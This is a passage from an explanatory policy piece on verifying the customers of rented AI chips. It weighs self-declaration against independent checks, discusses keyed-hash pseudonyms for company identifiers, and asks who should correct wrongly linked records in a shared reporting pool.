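Self-declaration is fast, and some fields have few other sources. Harrow could not use any register to find out who directs a training run, for example. Prosecutors can also use a false signed statement later. But declarations are least reliable when customers have something serious to hide.

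The Bureau of Industry and Security is much stricter about chips than about customers. Its January rule requires an independent American laboratory with no financial interest in any party to the deal to test samples from every shipment. But the list of remote users can be based on what the buyer tells the applicant, although the bureau says it will routinely confirm relevant parts of the certifications.

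That difference is hard to defend if the main worry is who uses the chips. Regulators could require a similarly independent check of the parent and end-customer fields for contracts above a certain size. A good start would be to require the kind of document that the London Stock Exchange requests before it records a parent, such as an accounts filing. The check would add weeks and legal fees, and auditors could miss a well-hidden contract like the one between Tarn AI and Sedge Systems. These drawbacks seem acceptable for a contract worth tens of millions of dollars.

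#### Legal names or pseudonyms?

Names are easier to check, and officials can search for them in other records. But a competitor could learn a lot from a list of who rents how many chips. Tan told The Straits Times that confidentiality agreements bind most Malaysian operators, and that the first priority should be a secure and confidential way to report.

As with trade reports, countries could replace each company's identifier with a shared code. The obvious method, a hash, wouldn't protect LEIs. A hash is a calculation that turns any text into a string of characters and is practically impossible to reverse, but there are only about 3.4 million LEIs and they are all public, so anyone could hash every one in seconds and look up which LEI matches each code.

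A keyed hash solves this by adding a secret key to the calculation, so someone without the key can't test guesses. If all the countries used the same key, Tarn Pacific would still get the same code everywhere. The countries would also have to hash the parent's LEI, or the pool couldn't group subsidiaries. They would have to correct typing errors before hashing, because one wrong character changes the whole result.

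The main drawback of pseudonyms is that analysts could no longer compare names, addresses or former names, so any customer without an exact code would drop out of the matching. Every country would also have to trust the others with the key. Pseudonyms therefore suit routine totals best. When a total passed the threshold, analysts could ask the reporting country for the name. Malaysia's minister has suggested something similar for re-exports of chips, saying US authorities "can always check with the government" if they need confirmation, according to The Vanguard USA.

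#### Who should correct a wrong link?

Suppose Norway's regulator wrongly links Tarn Pacific to Tarn Labs, an unrelated developer in another country, because their names are similar. Tarn Labs has the strongest reason to correct the mistake, but it may not know about it. If the regulator notifies every company it links, it will also warn developers that are hiding a split run.

The regulator could investigate a link privately for a fixed period, then notify both companies before suspending an account or sharing a name abroad. The source column would show who had to correct an error. Osier would correct its own sales figures, a register its own entry, and the regulator any link its analysts had inferred. The pool would then have to send the correction to every country that had received the link, or Tarn Labs would face the same questions elsewhere.

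Companies also have to correct their own past reports, but a company that expects a fine may keep quiet. When the Bureau of Industry and Security said in November that its older control on chips was broader than some companies had thought, it told those in violation to disclose this voluntarily, according to Holland & Knight. A short period for corrections without penalty would improve the data, but it might also encourage careless first reports, so it should probably exclude customers who gave false information on purpose.
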